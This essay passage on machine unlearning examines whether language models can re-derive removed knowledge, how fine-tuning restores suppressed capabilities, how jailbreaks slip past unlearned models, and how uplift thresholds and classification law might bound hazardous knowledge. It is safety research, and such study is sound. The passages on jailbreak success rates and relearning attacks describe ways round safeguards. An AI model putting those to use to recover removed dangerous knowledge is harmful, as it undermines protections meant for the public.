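*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with places given labels such as "City 50337". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between these places and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, with some noise in the numbers. No document identified the places. Afterwards, a model could identify City 50337 as Paris, name its country and suggest what people eat there, without seeing any distances in the prompt or writing out its reasoning. When the researchers instead put up to 200 examples in the prompt, the model essentially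 failed, so it had probably worked out the answer during training.

In four other tasks, models inferred facts such as a coin's bias from individual flips and a function's definition from input-output pairs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where the researchers compared them. The ability was unreliable, though, and the models never learned some of the functions.

Such hints are hard to handle with provenance. Suppose a collection contains exact distances from an unnamed place to 100 cities. Any three of them normally determine the place, so there are 161,700 witnesses, and a deletion set has to include at least 98 of the 100 distances. Even the remaining two may reveal the place, because they narrow it down to two points, and if one is in the ocean, a reader who knows that the place is a large city can rule that point out.

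Still, Treutlein and colleagues made the inference fairly easy. The models already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to learn, from about 5,000 examples per place, which city a label referred to. Hints about a laboratory technique would probably be rarer, and would be mixed with billions of words about other things.

Later research gives mixed evidence. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several cases in which models inferred things not stated in their training data. In one, a model trained on examples of insecure code could report that the code it writes is insecure. But *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews work showing that models often fail on questions that require combining two facts, even when they have learned both.

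*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used invented data to study two-step questions in which the two facts were linked by a person or thing that had never served as the link in a two-step training example. A standard model answered almost none of them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that models struggled even when the prompt contained all the facts. The prompt gave three people's birth years and stated that three others were each born in the same year as someone else, and the model had to give one person's birth year. Even at the largest size tested, 8 billion parameters, only transformers (the usual design for language models) did better than chance, getting about 50% right instead of 33%. Most of that advantage vanished when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

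These models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first. A model that does write it out can state the first fact and then use it to recall the second, so these results are weak evidence of what the best current systems can derive when they reason before answering.

Research on filtering has not settled the question either. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. The models may have inferred it, or the filters may have missed some unwanted passages, which often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford also trained models of different sizes on filtered data and, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), found that filtering reduced performance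 on the removed subject more in larger models. One might expect the opposite if larger models were filling the gaps by inference, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### Removing a result and asking for it back

A more direct test is to remove a result and see whether the model can derive it again. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed this as a way to find out whether language models can make scientific discoveries or only repeat what they have read. For a result T, such as a theorem, the developer first removes its "forget-closure", which consists of

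- direct statements of T, including proofs and computer code,
- paraphrases of those statements,
- the lemmas, or intermediate results, that lead to T,
- chains of reasoning that reach T indirectly, and
- other formulations that give the same answer.

The tester then checks that nothing has leaked through, gives the model a set of permitted axioms and tools, and asks it to derive T. The tester judges the result with a proof checker such as Lean or, for a program, a hidden set of test cases. Yang suggested starting with a theorem of moderate difficulty or with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds a word in a long text quickly. The paper is a proposal and contains no results.

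Yang's procedure deliberately leaves the model one way to derive T, the long derivation from the permitted axioms, so the forget-closure isn't a deletion set despite its name. If the model completes that derivation, a scientist can treat the result as evidence of discovery, but a developer who wanted T gone has to treat it as evidence that the unlearning failed. The model could also succeed because the unlearning was incomplete and it remembered T.

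Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, carried out part of this plan. They trained three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to stop revealing 20 famous algorithms, one at a time. After this training, an average of 90–96% of the answers to test questions showed no knowledge of the targeted algorithm. They then gave the model a programming problem that needed the algorithm or something equally fast. The model could run code and received comments on failed attempts. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded for two of the models.

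| Algorithm and its purpose | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, no hint | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, step-by-step hint | Gemma-4-12B, no hint | Gemma-4-12B, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (largest sum of neighbouring numbers) | 96.1 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| Dijkstra (shortest routes) | 55.5 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 100.0 |
| KMP (finding a word in a text) | 0.0 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 85.9 |
| Strassen (multiplying matrices) | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
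| Average of all 20 | 30.1 | 72.5 | 35.2 | 73.2 |

Without hints, the three models between them recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms, and they recovered simple ones far more often than difficult ones. With step-by-step hints, the two models in the table each solved every problem at least once, which is ununlearning as Shumailov and colleagues define it.

Zhao and colleagues trained the models not to reveal the algorithm but did not systematically remove the lemmas that lead to it, so they did not run Yang's full test. They also admit that some knowledge of the algorithm may remain. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the Qwen model still revealed something in 28% of its answers, so its success may have come partly from memory.

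Some failures may also have had little to do with reasoning. In a separate experiment with four models, the researchers left the weights unchanged and only prevented the models from writing the algorithm's name, which lowered the success rate by an average of 23 percentage points. The name apparently helps a model recall the method, and without it the model often can't reconstruct what it has learned.

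Zhao and colleagues take their results as a sign that current models have limited ability to invent. But small models rediscovered 11 of 20 algorithms, which is a poor result for a developer who needs a model not to regain the knowledge.

### A proof that nobody had written

Much stronger models can now derive results that were never in their training data. An example is 3-SAT, a standard logic problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, which is more than a quadrillion for 50 variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hardest cases always take exponential time.

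Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October 2026, with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens. Lean has checked the proof. The model can't have remembered the result, because nobody had published such an algorithm and many papers had assumed that none exists.

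Strictly speaking, the algorithm had always been in the deductive closure of ordinary mathematics, because it follows from the axioms. A closure under every valid rule is therefore far too large to be useful. By that standard, anyone who knows the axioms knows every theorem, and a developer could remove a theorem only by removing the axioms. A closure under a short list of rules is too small, because a good reasoner can use other rules, or prove new lemmas and reason from them. For example, a perfect Success-DU score with EDU-RELAT's 48 rules shows only that those rules don't lead to the target.

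The useful set lies between the two and contains whatever a particular reasoner could derive from the remaining facts with a given amount of time or computation. For a small model answering without written reasoning, this set may be smaller than the closure under the 48 rules, because such models often fail to take even two steps. The set is much larger for the model that solved 3-SAT, and nobody can list its contents in advance.

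Someone can also question the unlearned model and have a stronger model reason from its answers. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them when a better reasoner appears, so a deletion that was deep at release can become superficial without any change to the weights.

Mathematics, however, is unusually well suited to reasoning, because the axioms are enough to settle the question and a proof checker can confirm the answer in seconds or hours. In biology and chemistry, many facts are known only because someone did an experiment. A model can propose a procedure, but reasoning alone often can't establish whether it works. Hazardous knowledge that consists of measurements, or of practical details found by trial and error, may therefore be much harder to derive again than a theorem.

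### Making the derivation longer

Removal can still be worthwhile even if it only makes the knowledge harder to recover. In the least-effort calculation for Susan's city, deleting t0 and a left the target derivable but raised the effort required from zero to ten hours. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar argument about their filtered models. They concede that 10,000 training steps is not much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. But an attacker would also need good training material, which they think could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help.

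Developers may be able to make relearning even harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also used gradient ascent during pre-training to push the model away from the subject. Bringing a one-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered model took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. They tested medical knowledge in general, which is broader and less dangerous than what a developer would want to remove.

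In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues reported. They argue that removing harmful data can't by itself ensure slow recovery, partly because safe data may support the same task. A developer who claims that removal delays recovery should therefore measure the delay against the strongest recovery attempts that testers can make.

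Any such measurement also depends on the reasoner. Better models will work through a long argument with less effort, but they can't make a cell culture grow faster. Removing an experimental result should therefore cause a more lasting delay than removing a conclusion that follows from facts the model keeps.

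## Where the boundary of hazardous knowledge should lie

Even a developer who could measure such a delay exactly would have to decide whether it was worth what the model lost. In a provenance calculation, someone has to choose the target and give each supporting fact i a cost, w_i, for the harm that removing it would do. The best deletion set is then the cheapest one:

minimise Σ w_i X_i, subject to every witness losing at least one fact

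Methods for choosing which facts to remove from a model have so far mostly not accounted for the loss to people who need those facts. Searching for the smallest deletion set gives every fact the same weight. DUMIC weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, which is unrelated to who needs the fact.

### Harmless parts of a dangerous whole

Many facts that support a dangerous use also support good ones, which is known as the dual-use problem. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge, such as a single fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from different fields. A harmful capability can emerge from pieces that are each harmless alone and needed in medicine or teaching.

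Suppose a dangerous procedure needs a culture technique, f, and either of two purification steps, r or s. Its polynomial is f(r + s), so the minimal deletion sets are {f} and {r, s}. If vaccine makers depend on f, someone might give it a removal penalty of 100, and give the obscure steps r and s penalties of 3 and 4. Removing r and s then has the lowest total penalty, 7. If it later turns out that hospitals use s, and its penalty rises to 120, removing f has the lowest penalty, even though the derivations haven't changed.

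Some facts are too valuable to remove at any price. Let B be the facts that someone insists on keeping. No acceptable deletion set exists if

k ∈ Ω(B, R)

since the target k then follows from facts that nobody may touch. The high-school chemistry course that Bogen and colleagues describe is a set of this kind, because it is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules.

Adding up the losses from forgetting each fact can also mislead when one fact can replace another. A hospital that can purify its product with either r or s loses little if the model forgets one, but a great deal if it forgets both. A developer could handle this by listing the useful results and requiring that they stay derivable, as Makhija and Gatterbauer's integer program allows, but someone would have to write that list too.

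What a model should forget also depends on what the user already knows. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who knows nearly everything needed to make a toxic molecule and lacks only the details of one chemical reaction. Those details would be innocuous to almost anyone else, but they would give this user the last of the knowledge needed to make the molecule.

Removing knowledge can even make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues note that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid them in new settings. They also suggest that a model that has lost one way of making a substance might find another that is harder to detect, though they cite no experiment showing this. They expect developers to keep revising their targets as new routes to harm emerge.

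### Listing what is forbidden

The most obvious way to draw the boundary is to list what the model must not know. Such a list can easily be too short or too long. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to stop an image generator from drawing Spiderman. The developer could delete every copyrighted picture of him but miss photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would work better but remove far more than the developer wanted.

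Governments have long experience with lists of this kind. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009 and still in force in 2025, sets the main rules for classified information. Before classifying information, an authorised official must decide that disclosing it could damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. Agencies then write guides listing the information their staff should treat as secret.

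The order has rules for both paraphrases and combinations, which make unlearning difficult. Under its rule on derivative classification, anyone who paraphrases or restates classified information, or puts it into a new form, must carry the secrecy markings over to the new document. The rule therefore treats all wordings of a fact as the same fact. Nobody has to list the wordings in advance, because a trained person compares each new document with the guide.

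Under the rule on compilation, a combination of individually harmless items can be classified if it reveals an additional connection that meets the standard for secrecy and that the separate items don't reveal. If the secret's polynomial is ab, the rule forbids combining a and b but allows each alone. An agency can therefore protect the secret by keeping the two facts in separate reports, without losing either.

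A developer can't do this with a language model, because a model that knows both facts already holds the compilation. The developer has to either remove a or b and accept the loss, or keep both and use suppression to block answers that combine them.

The order also limits the list to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and it excludes basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. Information stays unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether it needs to be secret. A developer could copy this rule by weighting its calculation toward keeping doubtful facts. But most of the biology that worries AI developers comes from universities and appears in open journals, so no official has drawn up a list of it.

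### The *Progressive* case

Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. Under the 1954 Act that replaced it, the category covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material, and using that material to generate energy, except data the government has removed from the category. This information is called "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. The definition depends on what the information is about, not where it came from, so the government can apply it to something a private person works out independently.

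In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had pieced the account together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine had sent material from the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and had refused when the department asked it not to publish. The government argued that it could restrict even information from public sources if putting that information together created a grave danger.

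In March, a federal judge temporarily banned *The Progressive* from publishing the article. He thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November. No higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

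The 1954 Act sets a boundary much like the one deep unlearning requires, since it covers the target knowledge however someone arrives at it. But Morland and everyone else still had the public facts he had started from. An injunction could delay one article but could not stop others from making the same deductions. A developer who removes a conclusion from one model is in a similar position if its premises remain in libraries and other models.

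Secrecy also makes the boundary hard to check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, notes that much of the information needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. A company without access to the secrets can't list the facts its model should lack.

### Listing what to keep

A developer can instead list what the model should keep and remove everything else. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, do this with a version of the usual recipe:

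L = λL_f + (1 − λ)L_r

L_r is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. L_f needs no forget set, because the model writes its own:

L_f = average of log p(x) over texts x that the model generates

Here p(x) is the probability that the model gives to text x. The idea is that a model's own output is a fair sample of what it knows. For texts of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, L_f also equals

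KL(p ‖ uniform) − T log V

The second term is fixed, so training reduces the first. This pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability, except where the retain set counteracts this.

Sasaki and colleagues tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 batches of four generated texts. The retain set was either medical instructions or maths problems. If a prompt made the trained model's output nearly uniform, the system replaced the output with a fixed refusal.

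The table shows the results with a medical retain set. The first two columns give the percentage of correct answers before and after exclusive unlearning, on medical questions and on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%. The other columns give the percentage of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) that worked. "Harmful list" means ordinary unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples, with the same retain set.

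| Model | Medical questions | MMLU | Jailbreaks, original model | Jailbreaks, harmful list | Jailbreaks, exclusive unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37 → 36 | 31 → 25 | 52.5 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43 → 45 | 39 → 30 | 18.1 | 25.5 | 0.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 34 → 35 | 35 → 24 | 14.2 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51 → 48 | 44 → 23 | 29.2 | 42.1 | 0.3 |

Three of the models got worse after unlearning the harmful list, probably because of the medical training. Medical training alone raised the success rate of jailbreaks on those three to between 39% and 60%. Unlearning the list stopped all the plain harmful questions in these tests, but it failed on jailbreaks because they disguised the questions, so that the models represented them more like ordinary requests than like the examples on the list. Exclusive unlearning blocked nearly all the jailbreaks because ordinary requests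 were also outside the retain set.

The method removed most of what makes a general model useful. The largest model's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 71% to less than 1%. Sasaki and colleagues accept this, and recommend the method only for specialised systems whose purpose someone can define clearly. They also found that the harmful abilities remained, because further training on just 400 ordinary instructions raised the attack success rate to about 40%.

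Biology poses a more serious problem for exclusive unlearning. The general questions the model could still answer afterwards were often about health, care or biology, because it represented them much like the medical text it was keeping. It represented the harmful questions, which came from two general collections, very differently from medicine. Questions about dangerous viruses would be a much harder test, because much of virology is medicine.

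A keep list simplifies the provenance calculation, because listed facts must stay and all others can be deleted without penalty. The developer removes everything that isn't listed and then checks whether the target still follows from what is left. With a fixed set of Datalog rules, this takes polynomial time and doesn't require a search for the minimum-weight deletion set. If the target does still follow, someone has to shorten the list. An omission from a keep list also removes something useful, rather than leaving something dangerous in the model as an omission from a forbidden list can.

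### Counting only the added help

Developers' safety frameworks instead use uplift, which is how much a model helps someone beyond what that person could do without it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's framework all set uplift thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Google's also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

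| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Work that would otherwise need one of a small number of world-leading specialists | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
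| OpenAI, tier 2 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating "known biological or chemical threats" | Unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021" |
| OpenAI, tier 3 | An expert | Developing "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | None |
| Google, uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI |

OpenAI's tier 3 also covers a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, could make a biological threat without human help.

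A developer could adapt the least-effort calculation to measure uplift. Let E be the least effort needed to derive the target without the model, and E′ the least effort with it. The requirement is then

E − E′ ≤ L

where L is the most help that anyone is willing to allow. In Susan's case, suppose that asking the model takes no time, and that finding a fact without it takes the same number of hours as before, such as one for a and two for b. The sentence t0 is not available elsewhere. Without the model, the quickest route is through a and b, so E is three hours.

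| Facts removed from the model | Hours needed with the model | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| t0 | 0 | 3 |
| t0, d, a | 1 | 2 |
| t0, d, b, c | 2 | 1 |
| All five | 3 | 0 |

The two minimal deletion sets are no longer equally good. If the developer deletes {t0, d, a}, the user can still get Susan's tenancy from the model and look up Elm Court on a map, which saves two hours. If the developer deletes {t0, d, b, c}, the model saves the user only the map lookup. The developer has to choose the second set if L is one hour, but doesn't need to delete anything if L is three hours.

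This gives facts that are hard to find elsewhere more weight than facts in every textbook, which seems right. But it needs a number of hours for every fact, and separate numbers for each kind of user, since an expert already knows much of what a novice would have to look up. The frameworks give neither, and their thresholds don't specify which facts a developer should remove. They rely on tests of the whole model and on expert judgement, and a model that crosses a threshold gets stronger safeguards, such as filters and better protection of its weights. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* similarly rules out deploying a model with "High" capabilities until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks.

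Whether a model's help counts as hazardous depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares it with the AI models of 2023 and OpenAI with the tools of 2021, so the help still counts even if a newer rival offers the same help. Google's threshold also uses a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. But when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google may consider what other public models can do. If one of them has the same capability and weaker safeguards, releasing Google's model adds less risk.

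That is sensible for a single release but could work badly across the industry. If a rival's model already gives everyone all the facts about Susan, E falls to zero and no later model adds anything. Two companies could each justify a release by pointing to the other. The pre-insertion baseline used for databases would have the same problem, since anything an earlier source had revealed could stay.

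### Who would set the costs

Under the executive order, named officials choose the targets and are accountable for their predictions of damage. No public body does this for biology or software. Unlearning researchers have often left this choice to language models, which picked the terms for O'Brien and colleagues' filter and rated the GitHub passages for WMDP.

Developers set the thresholds for uplift and decide whether their own models have reached them. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision may well have been an improvement, but Anthropic was changing a threshold it had to meet. OpenAI relied on test results and expert assessments when it concluded that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. Google acknowledges that its assessments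 will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic argues that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers have made an adequate case for safety.

Judging the harm of removing knowledge requires different people from those who set the hazard thresholds. A weapons expert can say which facts would help an attacker most, but a vaccine maker or a chemistry teacher is better placed to say what losing those facts would do. A company also has a commercial reason to overstate the harm of removing anything that its customers use.

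The right boundary may also differ between users. Some people need detailed information about security flaws, while others could use it to do harm, so Barez and colleagues want access to depend on context. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from its filters. A developer could also offer a reduced model to the public and a full one to vetted laboratories, weighing the harms and benefits separately for each. Someone would have to vet the laboratories, much as for a security clearance.

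Outsiders would struggle to check any of these numbers. A table showing which facts contribute most to a weapon would need guarding as closely as DUMIC's list of supporting facts, and the government also keeps some of its classification guides secret. Reviewers would need to see the numbers and the derivations but could not be free to publish them.
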